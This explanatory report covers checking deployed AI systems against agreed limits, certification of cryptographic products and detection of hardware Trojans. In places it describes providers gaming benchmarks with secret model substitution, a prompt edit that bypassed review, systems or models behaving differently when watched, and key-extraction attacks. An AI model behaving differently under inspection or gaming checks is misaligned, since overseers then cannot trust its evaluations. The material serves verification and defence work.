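# Verifying that a deployed AI system keeps agreed constraints over time

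## What it means to check a released AI system against agreed limits

Verifying a deployed AI system means checking, after release, that the system still stays within limits its provider has agreed to. These limits, or constraints, appear in contracts, in regulators' approvals and in proposals for agreements between states. The provider runs the system and claims that it keeps to the constraints. The verifier checks that claim, and may be a customer, a regulator, an outside evaluator or another government. Developers now routinely test models before release, but checking them afterwards is newer and has few settled methods. Makers of secure chips and cryptographic products have faced a similar problem for decades.

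Suppose a company sells a hospital group access to a language model. In the contract, the company promises to serve a named version that an outside laboratory tested, and promises that fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers will recommend a drug dose outside the approved range. Six months later, the name on the invoice is the same and nobody has complained. But the hospital sees only the model's answers, so it can't directly check whether the company has kept its promises. The company may have moved the model to cheaper hardware, edited its instructions or swapped in a smaller model at busy hours. If an answer recommends a wrong dose, the hospital can't tell from that answer alone whether the error rate is still within the contract's limit.

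### Four kinds of constraint

An identity constraint specifies which model must answer, and the model's name alone is not specific enough. A model is a file of weights, the numbers set during training. Providers often store each weight with fewer bits (at lower precision) to save memory and money, which can alter some answers. Most services also put hidden instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's input. A usable identity constraint therefore covers weights, precision and system prompt, and the evidence has to tie all three to the machine that produced the answer. Customers have almost none of that evidence. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a user who cannot access the weights or the provider's machines and must infer the model from its replies. Some substitution happens openly. According to a trade report relayed by the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 in *AI模型名實不符引關注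 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), Anthropic passes some sensitive requests for its Fable 5 model to the weaker Opus 4.8 and notifies the user, and the model marketplace OpenRouter turns on reduced-precision weights by default.

An AI system's hidden instructions can matter as much as its weights. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. Its developer, xAI, blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt in the early hours of 14 May (The Decoder, 2025). A verifier who checked only the weights would not have detected such a change.

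A conduct constraint limits how often the system does something forbidden. The evidence is a count of violations in a sample of real or realistic answers, and the rule for what counts as one. The agreement has to include that rule, because a stricter judge finds a higher rate of violations in the same answers. Kaur (2026) makes this point about safety tests in general in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

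A change constraint specifies what the provider may alter without new tests. To check it, the verifier needs a complete record of changes and a comparison of each version with the previous one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls for timestamps and automatic traceability to earlier versions. The agreement must also define which events require reassessment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Its proposed triggers for reassessment include model updates, jumps in capability, wider deployment and new information about threats. It also proposes that the safety case define the model version, setting and capability level beyond which the argument no longer holds. The hard part is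 keeping the record complete, because a log contains only the changes that went through the logging process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that whoever edited Grok's prompt had bypassed xAI's existing review.

A use constraint limits what computing hardware does, for example by banning training runs above a certain size or any AI work on a given set of chips. To confirm that the banned work did not happen, the verifier needs an account of all the work that did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how an operator can collect receipts for all the work its chips did in a month and add them up to show that none of it was AI. Receipts cannot cover chips that the verifier does not know exist. How much work must be examined in detail depends on the rule. *Verifying International Agreements on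 AI* (2025) argues that, to check that a party has refrained from some kind of AI development, inspectors can first establish how much computing went into any development and then examine only that part.

### Why a test before release does not settle the matter

The laboratory tested one version of the hospital's model, with one set of questions, against the attacks known at the time, and all three can change. Providers retrain models, refresh their data and connect new tools, and any of these steps may invalidate earlier evidence. The rate of dangerous answers may also change while the model's weights stay the same. For example, if the hospital opens a service built for pharmacists to patients, the model will receive different questions. Attackers also learn from one another. A filter that stopped every known attack in January may not stop those published by June, and once someone demonstrates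 a way around it, called a break, thousands of users who could not have found it themselves can use it.

Test conditions also differ from those in real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that developers mostly run these tests in controlled environments, and that a model may give different answers to the same input.

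So a test result needs something like an expiry date, and the data do not provide one. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, divides the task into calendar-based review, continuous monitoring, scheduled challenge and reassessment after particular events. Only some of this requires rerunning old tests. The framework's intervals and thresholds are illustrative defaults, so each organisation has to justify its own.

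### Honest faults and cheating

How much a verifier has to check depends on what it suspects. An honest provider may have a misconfigured server or an update with an unnoticed side effect, but it will hand over its logs and won't have tried to keep the fault from appearing on test questions. So a modest random sample is usually enough to find a sizable fault.

A provider can cheat on only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* examines providers that recognise benchmark questions and answer those from the promised model, and others that mix its answers with a substitute's. *API-TAIL* (2026) models the mixing as an endpoint that sends each request to a substitute with some fixed probability and to the promised model otherwise. A low probability is difficult for the verifier because most replies still come from the promised model, while the provider still saves money.

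The same work also protects honest providers from false accusations. Providers differ in how much randomness they allow in word choice, in their default instructions and in the software they run, and they usually don't document these choices. A verifier who compares a provider's service with a single trusted copy of the model can mistake these differences for model substitution.

Checking a system takes much more time and access if the auditor assumes the company may be deceptive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit that typically takes a few weeks and uses the ordinary programming interface plus some non-public information. The highest is continuous verification meant to detect active deception, with full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance. Some cases fall between honest and dishonest companies, such as Grok's,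 where by xAI's account an individual acted against the company's own rules. For this reason, security engineers write down a threat model, a list of who might cheat or attack and with what access, skill and money. "We trust the provider" is too coarse an entry, because a provider has employees, contractors and suppliers.

### Commitments, signatures, attestation and proofs

A provider that breaks the agreed limits can also falsify its logs. *Beyond Training* (2026) therefore distinguishes monitoring, which produces evidence about what a system is doing, from verification, which gives assurance that the evidence is trustworthy. Verification draws on four tools from cryptography and computer security.

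A commitment is a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The provider can publish a commitment to its weights on the day of the laboratory's test, and if it later presents different weights, they will not match the commitment. The commitment does not show that the provider is running the weights it committed to.

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given file, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. According to Chen, Moody and colleagues in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, it is used to detect unauthorised modification, authenticate the signatory and provide evidence to a third party. Here too, the running system can differ from the file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) analyses a case in which the original weights exist at one precision but the service runs a compressed conversion of them,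 and someone has to check the conversion.

Attestation is a statement, signed by hardware, about the software it is running. RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* describes a scheme in which a machine produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence against a policy, and a third party, such as a bank's server, uses the result to decide whether to interact with the machine. All of this depends on the chip keeping its signing key secret, even from the machine's owner.

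A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a mathematical statement is true while revealing nothing else. NIST gives the example of proving that a public number is a valid signing key by showing that it is the product of two suitable secret primes, without disclosing them. For an AI service, the provider would prove that the committed weights produce this answer to this question, and could keep the weights secret.

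These tools help mainly with checks of identity and, to some extent, of change and use, but they do little for checks of conduct. A model with flawless attestation can still recommend the wrong dose, and someone has to count those errors to find out how often they happen.

### How many checks are enough

Two formulas cover most of the counting. Suppose a fraction s of some set of items is bad: answers from a substitute model, say, or falsified entries in a log. One random check lands on a good item with probability 1 − s. If the checks are independent, all k of them land on good items with probability (1 − s)^k, so the chance of finding at least one bad item is

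1 − (1 − s)^k.

*SciCheck* (2026) uses random sampling to check claims about training. A scientist submits a record of a training run, and the verifier recomputes a few randomly chosen segments. If 10% of the segments are fabricated, 29 checks catch the fraud with 95% probability and take about one to four seconds of computing. Ten checks would miss it about 35% of the time. Nuclear inspectors plan their samples by similar reasoning, because they cannot measure every container.

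The second formula applies when the verifier has checked for violations and found none. If the true rate of violations is p, the probability that n independent checks all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. A rate higher than 3/n would have produced at least one violation more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who reported series of operations without a complication, and advised using it for n above 30.

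Since both formulas come from the same equation, one table serves for both.

| Share of bad items to detect, or rate to rule out | Random checks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The hospital's ceiling of 1 in 10,000 is in the bottom row and requires about 30,000 clean answers. For comparison, Kaur considers AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. Passing all 520 shows only that a model's failure rate is below about 0.57%, a bound 57 times the hospital's ceiling.

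A contract that requires no violations in a sample of 30,000 will fail most compliant providers unless their true rates are far below the ceiling. A provider with a true rate of 1 violation in 20,000, comfortably within the limit, should expect 1.5 violations in that sample and has only about a 22% chance of having none. If the hospital spreads its 30,000 checks evenly over six months, about 1,150 fall in any given week. Even if those checks find no violations, they only rule out rates above about 1 in 385 for that week, so a week with a rate well over the ceiling could pass unnoticed.

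Kaur suggests reducing the number of tests by replacing fixed prompts with attacks that separate safe systems from unsafe ones. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failed attempt is as strong a sign of safety as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts are that a system's violation rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. These percentages are illustrative, and the verifier would need to know how its own attacks perform on systems already known to be safe or unsafe.

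Both formulas assume that the draws are random and independent, and that the party being inspected cannot predict them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes checking how data centres use their chips by having the chips save copies of the weights at random moments, because an operator who knew the schedule could load false weights just beforehand. A lack of independence is harder to notice. Thirty thousand rewordings of one question amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent checks. The sample must also come from the users the bound is meant to cover, so a sample of pharmacists' questions does not support a bound on what happens when patients ask.

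Sampling is unlikely to catch very rare tampering, even when the draws are perfect. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* divides a model of 7 billion weights into roughly 27 million blocks. If someone has altered a single block, a verifier who wants a 95% chance of finding it must recompute 95% of the blocks, which is almost as much work as recomputing them all. Sampling a model's behavior has the same weakness, because a model that misbehaves only on one secret phrase has a violation rate near zero in ordinary traffic.

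The arithmetic gives no protection against a system that behaves differently under inspection. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proved that no finite assessment can rule out an attacker who leaves the system alone until the verifier has certified it and then interferes. The paper compares this to the defeat devices that made cars comply only during tests.

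### What practitioners told NIST

A March 2026 NIST report by Rao and colleagues, AI 800-4, gives an idea of how much of this checking people in the field can do. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 specialists from federal agencies, one for 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and one with 157 attendees. It also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the attendees' remarks by theme. The report catalogues what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how well any monitoring method works. Its literature review stops at June 2025, before much of the research on checking deployed models was published.

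The paper sorts monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system continues to work as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether its infrastructure delivers consistent service. Human factors monitoring covers the system's quality and transparency for the people who use it. Security monitoring looks for exposure to attack and misuse, compliance monitoring for departures from laws, standards and other rules, and large-scale impacts monitoring for effects on human flourishing. Conduct constraints fit fairly well under functionality, security and compliance. None of the six definitions mentions identity, meaning whether the model in service is the one that was tested. Compliance, the category closest to agreed limits, drew a smaller share of both the workshop remarks and the literature, as did operational monitoring.

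Several of the gaps directly affect the hospital's problem. Attendees said monitoring lacked trusted standards, and asked whether anyone had established performance baselines and thresholds for acting on a deviation. Without a baseline from the day of release, nobody can demonstrate drift, a gradual change from what the laboratory tested. Correct labels for real answers are often late, expensive or missing, which makes any count of violations less reliable. People outside the provider also cannot directly see a model's data and components. The report cites an exercise in which teams had to find a model's hidden objective. The teams that succeeded relied largely on seeing some of the training data, and the one team denied that data failed.

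The practitioners had more questions about cheating than methods for dealing with it. They listed deceptive behaviour by the models themselves as a barrier, including models that act differently when someone is watching. One attendee asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures". Another observed that third-party evaluations "are often one-off events". The participants also did not agree on how often to check, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" If a hospital draws its sample of 30,000 answers once a month, a change made the day after one check can run for nearly a month before the next.

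## Certified cryptographic products: what a certificate is worth after it is issued

Few buyers can inspect a firewall, smart card or encryption library, so many governments buy only products that an outside laboratory has tested. Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of any IT product. FIPS 140 is a United States standard for cryptographic modules, which Canada also uses. These modules are the parts of a product that encrypt and sign data and hold the keys. Both schemes are more than twenty years old.

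### Who writes the claims, who tests and who pays

Under Common Criteria, the manufacturer writes a security target, a document that lists the security functions the product should have and specifies which parts the evaluation will cover. For many types of product, a published template called a protection profile sets out what the security target must include. An accredited laboratory sets up the product using the manufacturer's own guide, tests it against the security target and looks for vulnerabilities. A national authority then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate, which more than thirty countries recognise. Patel (2026), a former evaluator at an accredited US laboratory, reports in *SoK*, a study of how these evaluations fail, that an evaluation takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

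Many certificates also carry an evaluation assurance level, a grade for how thorough the evaluation was. The United States has dropped these grades and instead requires every product in a category to meet the same profile exactly.

FIPS 140 works in a similar way. According to NIST's *Process from Vendor to Validation*, the manufacturer hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module and sends its results to a validation programme that NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The programme charges a fee and assigns two reviewers, who exchange comments with the laboratory until they have settled every question.

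In both schemes, the manufacturer hires the laboratory. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a large study of Common Criteria certificates, calls this a conflict of interest because it gives a laboratory a reason to pass products that ought to fail. Government review should limit the damage, but outsiders can't repeat the tests to check whether it does, since laboratories usually keep their methods and results confidential.

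A certificate from either scheme applies to an evaluated configuration, meaning the exact version and settings the laboratory tested. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), a web page that NIST still updates, describes certificate 5581, for the Go programming language's cryptographic library. The certificate is active until 12 November 2031, covers the library only "when operated in approved mode" and gives no assurance about the strength of keys loaded from outside.

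The boundary can also leave out things that customers care about. Janovsky and colleagues mention a certified network camera whose certification report assumed that attackers could not connect a malicious device to the local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network interface. In such a case the manufacturer has in effect written its own threat model, and a buyer who doesn't read the security target won't know what the threat model leaves out.

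### Install the fix or stay certified

A certificate covers only one version of a product, so installing a security fix leaves the product uncertified. Suppose a government office runs a certified firewall, and the manufacturer releases a patch for a flaw that attackers already exploit. The office must choose between running uncertified software and keeping a certified version with a known flaw. Patel describes fleets of certified devices in which some have been patched and others still run the certified version. Common Criteria has a procedure, called assurance continuity, for extending a certificate to a slightly changed version, but it takes longer than attackers need to start using a flaw.

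The wait for a new certificate can be long. In April 2025, OpenSSL, a widely used free encryption library, added two algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) reports that the certificate for its module came in November 2026, about 19 months later. Modules spend part of such a delay in a queue. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* tracks an Intel module that spent at least 341 days on NIST's list of modules in process, 250 of them waiting for a review to start. In slides from October 2025, Lawlor (2025), who works for a testing laboratory, counted 236 modules on that list and seven validations issued in August and September. Lawlor also estimated that the programme had about 15 staff. To shorten the queue, the programme planned "focused" reviews of some simpler modules, which would presumably be faster but less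 thorough.

Improvements, like fixes, have to wait for certification. In December 2026 Hurst found 854 certificate records for FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard, but only 23 covered either of the new algorithms. Browsers already use such algorithms, but a customer whose rules require certified cryptography may have to go without them until the supplier ships a product with a certified module.

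A customer with the right certificate may still be running something other than what the laboratory tested. Hurst explains that a manufacturer may build its own copy of OpenSSL into a product, so updating the copy on the host computer does not update the one in the product. One program can contain several copies, each doing a different job. A customer who runs a certified module on an operating system the laboratory did not test is also outside the tested configuration.

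Certified modules also depend on code outside the certified boundary. Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* gives the example of U-Boot, which starts up many devices and, on some, checks that the firmware is genuine. Researchers at the security company Binarly, which the article's author advises, found previously unknown flaws in how U-Boot handled firmware files around the signature check, though the cryptography itself was sound. A customer reading the public certification documents could learn that a product contained some version of U-Boot, but not whether that version had the flaws.

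### Certificates with an expiry date

Since February 2017, FIPS 140 certificates have expired five years after a module's most recent validation. NIST then moves the module to a historical list, which federal agencies may not use for procurement. The five-year period is an administrative choice and applies to every fully validated module, whatever the module does.

In September 2026, all certificates under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, moved to the historical list. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, these certificates could stay active for five years or until 21 September 2026, and NIST scheduled the move for 22 September. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) covered the change as it took effect. NIST lets agencies continue to use the modules, but only in existing systems.

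A module goes on the historical list because its evidence is old or the rules have changed, and no module became weaker that week. NIST warns that a historical certificate may no longer correctly describe how to run the module in its certified mode. Agencies decide for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A module that relies on another module's functions joins the list when that module does, even if its own date is later. The consequences are partly commercial. *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, by Allison, who works for the Linux vendor CIQ, argues that historical certificates weaken a military contractor's evidence in an audit.

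The changeover also temporarily made the patch dilemma worse. Lawlor noted in October 2025 that manufacturers could no longer submit revalidations under FIPS 140-2. A manufacturer that had to change an older module in the year before the deadline would have had to certify it under the new standard or ship the fix without a certificate.

### What public vulnerability records show

Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure how certified products fare after laboratory evaluation. They collected records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the Common Criteria portal and wrote software to match them to the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known flaws. A match required the same manufacturer, a compatible version number and a sufficiently similar product name. Two of the researchers checked the results for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% of the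 proposed matches were correct.

The software linked 362 certificates, about 7% of the total, to at least one vulnerability. Of the matched vulnerabilities, 59% became public after the certification date and 41% before it. A buyer who checks for known flaws only on the day of certification would therefore miss most of those in the sample. The 59% is not a failure rate for laboratories, because they could not have found unpublished flaws by searching public sources. The 41% is harder to interpret, because the manufacturer may already have fixed an old flaw in the version it submitted, and the public documents often don't show whether it did.

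Products with higher assurance levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, but the relationship was modest. The rank correlation between level and average severity was −0.28, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring this shows that level accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in severity ranks. The correlation between level and the number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from chance. Manufacturers also don't choose levels at random. Products at high levels may be simpler or have narrower boundaries, and either difference could produce a correlation even if the evaluation had no effect.

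To see how manufacturers handle flaws in certified products, the researchers also read 25 maintenance updates, the public reports on minor changes to a certified product. They chose cases in which a vulnerability had appeared between the certification and the update. One update came three years after certification and fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was first certified. In another case, the manufacturer changed the manual so that a vulnerable feature, off by default, would stay off. Several updates classed the flaws as outside the certified boundary and left the reasoning in a confidential report. The maintenance procedure ought to ease the patch dilemma, but a manufacturer can also use it to maintain a certificate without fixing any flaws.

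The study probably undercounts flaws. Its software matched only 13% of certificates to a catalogue entry, and some flaws are never catalogued. Makers of smart cards mostly report flaws by other routes. The search found only two distinct vulnerabilities in cards, so the researchers left cards out of the statistics above. The study also overcounts in one respect, because the software counts a flaw anywhere in a product, including the parts that no laboratory was asked to examine.

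### Limited searches and unnoticed drift

Patel describes the same problems from inside the laboratory and sorts evaluation failures into nine classes. Seven come from manufacturers' decisions, such as claiming a feature that the shipped product lacks. The other two, shallow vulnerability analysis and drift after certification, come from the scheme. The taxonomy is based on public documents and one person's work at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021. Patel does not estimate how common each failure is.

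In evaluations based on a protection profile, the laboratory's vulnerability analysis consists of searching public sources for known flaws that might apply and trying them on the product. It assumes an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. This is much less than the weeks of expert attack that a buyer may picture. If the manufacturer has not disclosed that the product contains an old library, the evaluator can't look up that library's flaws. There is no procedure for finding a flaw that nobody has thought of, so the depth of the search depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. Researchers defeated one certified PIN-entry device with a paperclip, an attack that Patel says nobody had considered.

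A product can start to drift from its certified configuration once it is in use. An administrator may turn on an old cipher to support one outdated client, or forget to reverse a setting changed during troubleshooting. Some settings are lost when the device restarts. The instructions for the certified configuration are usually in a separate supplement, and Patel thinks administrators can run a certified product for years without learning that the supplement exists. Nobody gets a warning when a device leaves its certified state, and its entry in the list of certified products stays the same.

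Patel's main remedy is a command that makes a product report whether it is in its evaluated configuration. This is technically feasible, since cryptographic modules have for years indicated whether they are in their approved mode, and some manufacturers already supply a tool that checks a whole product's configuration. With such a command, an administrator could check every firewall each night and find a forgotten setting by morning.

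The command would not update an outdated certificate, as Patel acknowledges. It also relies on the product to report accurately. That is reasonable to assume when an administrator has made a mistake, but an intruder who controls the firewall or a dishonest manufacturer can make it give the expected answer. A verifier who suspects either needs a report that the product's own software cannot forge, which hardware attestation aims to provide.

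### ROCA: weak keys in certified chips

Two flaws in chips from the German manufacturer Infineon show that even the strictest evaluations can miss serious weaknesses. Infineon's security chips go into identity cards, passports, computers and login devices, and some are certified as resistant to highly capable attackers.

In 2017 researchers disclosed the first flaw, ROCA, which was in the library these chips used to generate RSA keys. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can recover the primes has the private key. Infineon's library chose primes with too much structure, so an attacker with enough computing power could work out private keys from some public keys without touching the card. The same structure left a statistical pattern in the public keys, so users could easily test their own. Janovsky and colleagues point out that most flaws have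 no such test.

Estonia's national identity cards, which citizens use to sign documents and vote online, contained one of the affected chips. The researchers had told Infineon first, and large users were supposed to hear of the flaw before the public. On 20 June 2017, a memo from an affected Austrian e-health provider went to all EU member states. It named two card products and the company that integrated them, which was not the chipmaker. Estonia's government could not tell from the memo that its cards were vulnerable. It found out only in early September, shortly before municipal elections with online voting.

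Janovsky and colleagues later tried to find the Estonian card from the public certificates. They started with the two products in the memo, followed references to two Infineon chips, and from there reached more than a hundred other certificates. The Estonian card was not among them because it used a different chip with the same library. To find it, they had to start with every chip that contained that version of the library, and an expert had to recognise that the library was the shared part.

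In November 2017 Estonia suspended the digital certificates on about 760,000 cards, which stopped the cards' use online. Holders could load new certificates from home or at a government office, so Estonia did not have to reissue every card at once. The new certificates used elliptic-curve keys instead of RSA. This worked because the cards also supported elliptic-curve cryptography, which the flaw did not affect.

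### EUCLEAK: 14 years and about 80 evaluations

Seven years after ROCA, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) reported the second flaw, a side channel. A side channel leaks information through timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions rather than through the intended output. When the chip made a digital signature, the duration of one calculation varied with a secret value. Roche recorded the chip's emissions and recovered the private key from them. With the key, an attacker can copy a login token such as the YubiKey 5, a small device that proves its owner's identity to websites.

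This attack requires much more than ROCA did. The attacker must obtain the device, open its case and record signals close to the chip for a few minutes. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. For the YubiKey, Roche also used an oscilloscope that cost about €30,000, but believes the basic equipment would have been enough. Extracting the key took about 24 hours of computing, which further work could reduce to less than an hour. The attacker must repeat the recording for each account and also steal the account's password if it has one. To escape notice, the attacker would also have to repackage the device before returning it, which Roche did not study.

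The vulnerable code had passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations and nearly 30 maintenance reviews between 2010 and 2024. All the evaluations were at the top two of the five levels for vulnerability assessment. If each evaluation had had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one of the 80 would find it would have been about 98%. Either the chance per evaluation was much smaller than 5%, or the evaluations were far from independent, and both are plausible. Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on this form of the calculation, and quotes a paper that considered it safe because no attack was known. Evaluators who shared this belief would all have skipped this calculation. Janovsky and colleagues add that the laboratory that first evaluates a product usually carries out its later evaluations too.

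Roche informed Infineon in April 2024, and by late July the company had a working patch. The patch did not help most chips already in use, because their owners usually can't update the cryptographic library. Yubico switched to its own library with firmware 5.7 in May 2024, but YubiKeys do not accept firmware updates, so every older YubiKey 5 remains vulnerable until its owner replaces it. Roche suspects that the flaw affects all Infineon security chips with the company's library, including chips in some passports, although he did not test any passports.

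According to NinjaLab, Infineon's patched library had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation when the flaw became public, so for a time the certified versions were the ones with the known flaw. Infineon offered Roche a chip with the patched library to test. He declined because the repair would be hard to confirm without the source code, and left the job to the evaluation laboratories, which can see it.

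He also advised people to keep using the affected keys, since they still protect against phishing, which is far more common than theft by someone equipped to copy a key. Websites can also limit the harm from a copied key, without relying on the chip being free of flaws. Each key keeps a counter that rises with every login, so if the copy and the original are both in use, the site will eventually receive a number that is too low and can lock the account.

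### What certification does catch

Finding ROCA and EUCLEAK took specialists, but most of a laboratory's work concerns simpler faults. An evaluator tries each encryption method on a device's list, one at a time, and may find that nine work when the manufacturer claimed twelve. The evaluator also presents an invalid identity certificate to check that the device rejects it. Patel writes that if the manufacturer lists its components honestly, the vulnerability search reliably catches known flaws in old libraries and other simple weaknesses. Attackers use such flaws too, and they take far less effort to exploit than a side channel.

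Manufacturers preparing for an evaluation may repair faults before the laboratory sees the product, and no public database records those repairs. Flaws are less severe at higher assurance levels, which is consistent with certification having a real benefit but does not prove it. Public certification reports are also useful. Roche used them to work out which Infineon chip families probably shared the flaw, and a buyer can use them to ask a manufacturer about a particular component.

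### AI models that change every week

The hospital group with the language model could ask for a certificate of this kind, covering one set of weights at one precision with one system prompt. The certificate would probably be out of date by the time it was issued. A provider that changed its model every week would release more than 80 versions in 19 months, the time between OpenSSL's release and its certificate. The owner of a firewall can stay on the certified version, but the hospital couldn't, because the provider runs the only copy of the model. If someone published a prompt that made the model recommend dangerous doses, the provider might change the model within days to fix the problem, and the hospital would then be using an untested model without having chosen to.

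Patel considers two ways to certify software that keeps changing, and finds that neither is workable yet. In the first, the laboratory certifies the process that produces new versions and tests a sample of them. This could expose a careless provider, but it might easily miss a single bad version. In the second, the laboratory certifies a small, stable core and lets everything around it change. For the hospital, the core could be a simple program that blocks any dose outside the approved range, whichever model proposed it. That would work for limits that a simple program can enforce, but not for a rule against misleading medical advice.

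The claims are also harder to write for a model. A laboratory can check a list of encryption methods one by one, but a model's behaviour can't be itemised in the same way, and Patel sees no clear answer to what a security requirement for a learned component should state. It could state a maximum error rate, but the hospital would then need about 30,000 more clean answers for each new version.

Shared components are a problem for AI too. Many companies build products on the same few base models, and a customer who doesn't know which one a product uses is in much the same position as Estonia in the summer of 2017. To trace a newly discovered flaw, a verifier needs a record of the base model and version behind each product. To fix the flaw, a provider can replace a hosted model for everyone at once, but it cannot replace weights that customers have downloaded, just as Yubico cannot repair keys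 it has already sold.

Patel also advises manufacturers to state in advance which kinds of update leave a product in its evaluated configuration. Before the first update, an AI provider and its customer could agree on such a list and on the tests each kind of change requires.

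## Comparing a manufactured chip with its design

The hospital could use hardware attestation to check which model answered its questions, but only if the chip that signs the attestation matches the design the verifier trusts. Proposals for governing AI through hardware also depend on chips matching their designs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could report how much computing a training run used, confirm their own location or stop working without a licence. Someone who secretly altered such a chip at the factory could make it sign false reports for years, and no software update would remove the alteration.

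Security engineers call a hidden, malicious change to a chip's circuits a hardware Trojan. Most companies that design chips own no factory, so they send a layout file, which specifies the shape and position of every transistor and wire, to an outside manufacturer called a foundry. An intruder who intercepts the file or a single foundry employee with access to it can alter it. A dishonest engineer or supplier can also add a Trojan during design. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues noted in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (2014) that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice, so researchers study ones they make themselves.

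### Why ordinary testing can miss a Trojan

Manufacturers test chips by feeding in inputs and checking the outputs. They choose inputs that exercise as many of the design's gates as possible, but a Trojan's gates are not in the design. An attacker can also make the Trojan activate only on a rare trigger. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, a tester who tries a billion values a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

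Some Trojans never produce a wrong output, so a tester who looked only at inputs and outputs would never find them. Becker and colleagues designed one that leaks an encryption key through the chip's power use. The altered gates compute the right answers but draw extra current for certain data. In noise-free simulations, someone who knew about the Trojan could pick out the correct key from the power readings.

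### Imaging the circuits

To inspect a chip's circuits in full, a laboratory removes the chip's layers one by one and images each with a scanning electron microscope, which can show features too small for an ordinary microscope. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) tested a shorter version on chips from four manufacturing generations. It covers only the lowest layer, which contains the standard cells. Standard cells are small ready-made blocks, such as a single logic gate, that designers take from a library of a few hundred types and repeat across the chip.

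The laboratory mills down the back of the chip, etches away the remaining silicon and takes thousands of pictures of the exposed cells. Software then stitches the pictures together, aligns them with the layout file and cuts out an image of each cell. Where the layout shows only filler, the software checks for vias, the vertical metal contacts that appear as bright dots in working cells. It compares all the other cells with reference images of the same cell types from the same chip. The method therefore needs a trusted layout file but no trusted sample chip. It would not reveal a rerouted wire in the layers above the cells.

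A red team made the changes and a blue team searched for them. The red team could not alter finished chips, so it altered the layout files instead, which creates the same kind of mismatch between chip and design. All About Circuits reported that the blue team did not know what to look for or where. Each chip had four added cells and six replaced ones, for a total of 40 changes among about 3.4 million cells.

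| Chip generation | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, few enough to check by hand. All three misses were replaced cells on the chip with the smallest features. Six replacements are too few to estimate a miss rate, and Puschner and colleagues could not tell whether noisy images or the cells themselves caused the misses. They suggested that a better microscope and better software would help.

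In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used the same images to measure how closely the vias of different cell types match. For each cell type, they aligned up to 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed much of the noise. They then overlaid each type on every other type of the same width but different function and measured the share of vias that coincided. That share averaged between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older generations and 0.50 at 28 nm. Five pairs matched perfectly at 28 nm, as did one at 90 nm and one at 40 nm. Most of the closest pairs compute opposite results, such as a gate that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. Sharper images from the back of the chip would not distinguish cells whose vias are in identical places.

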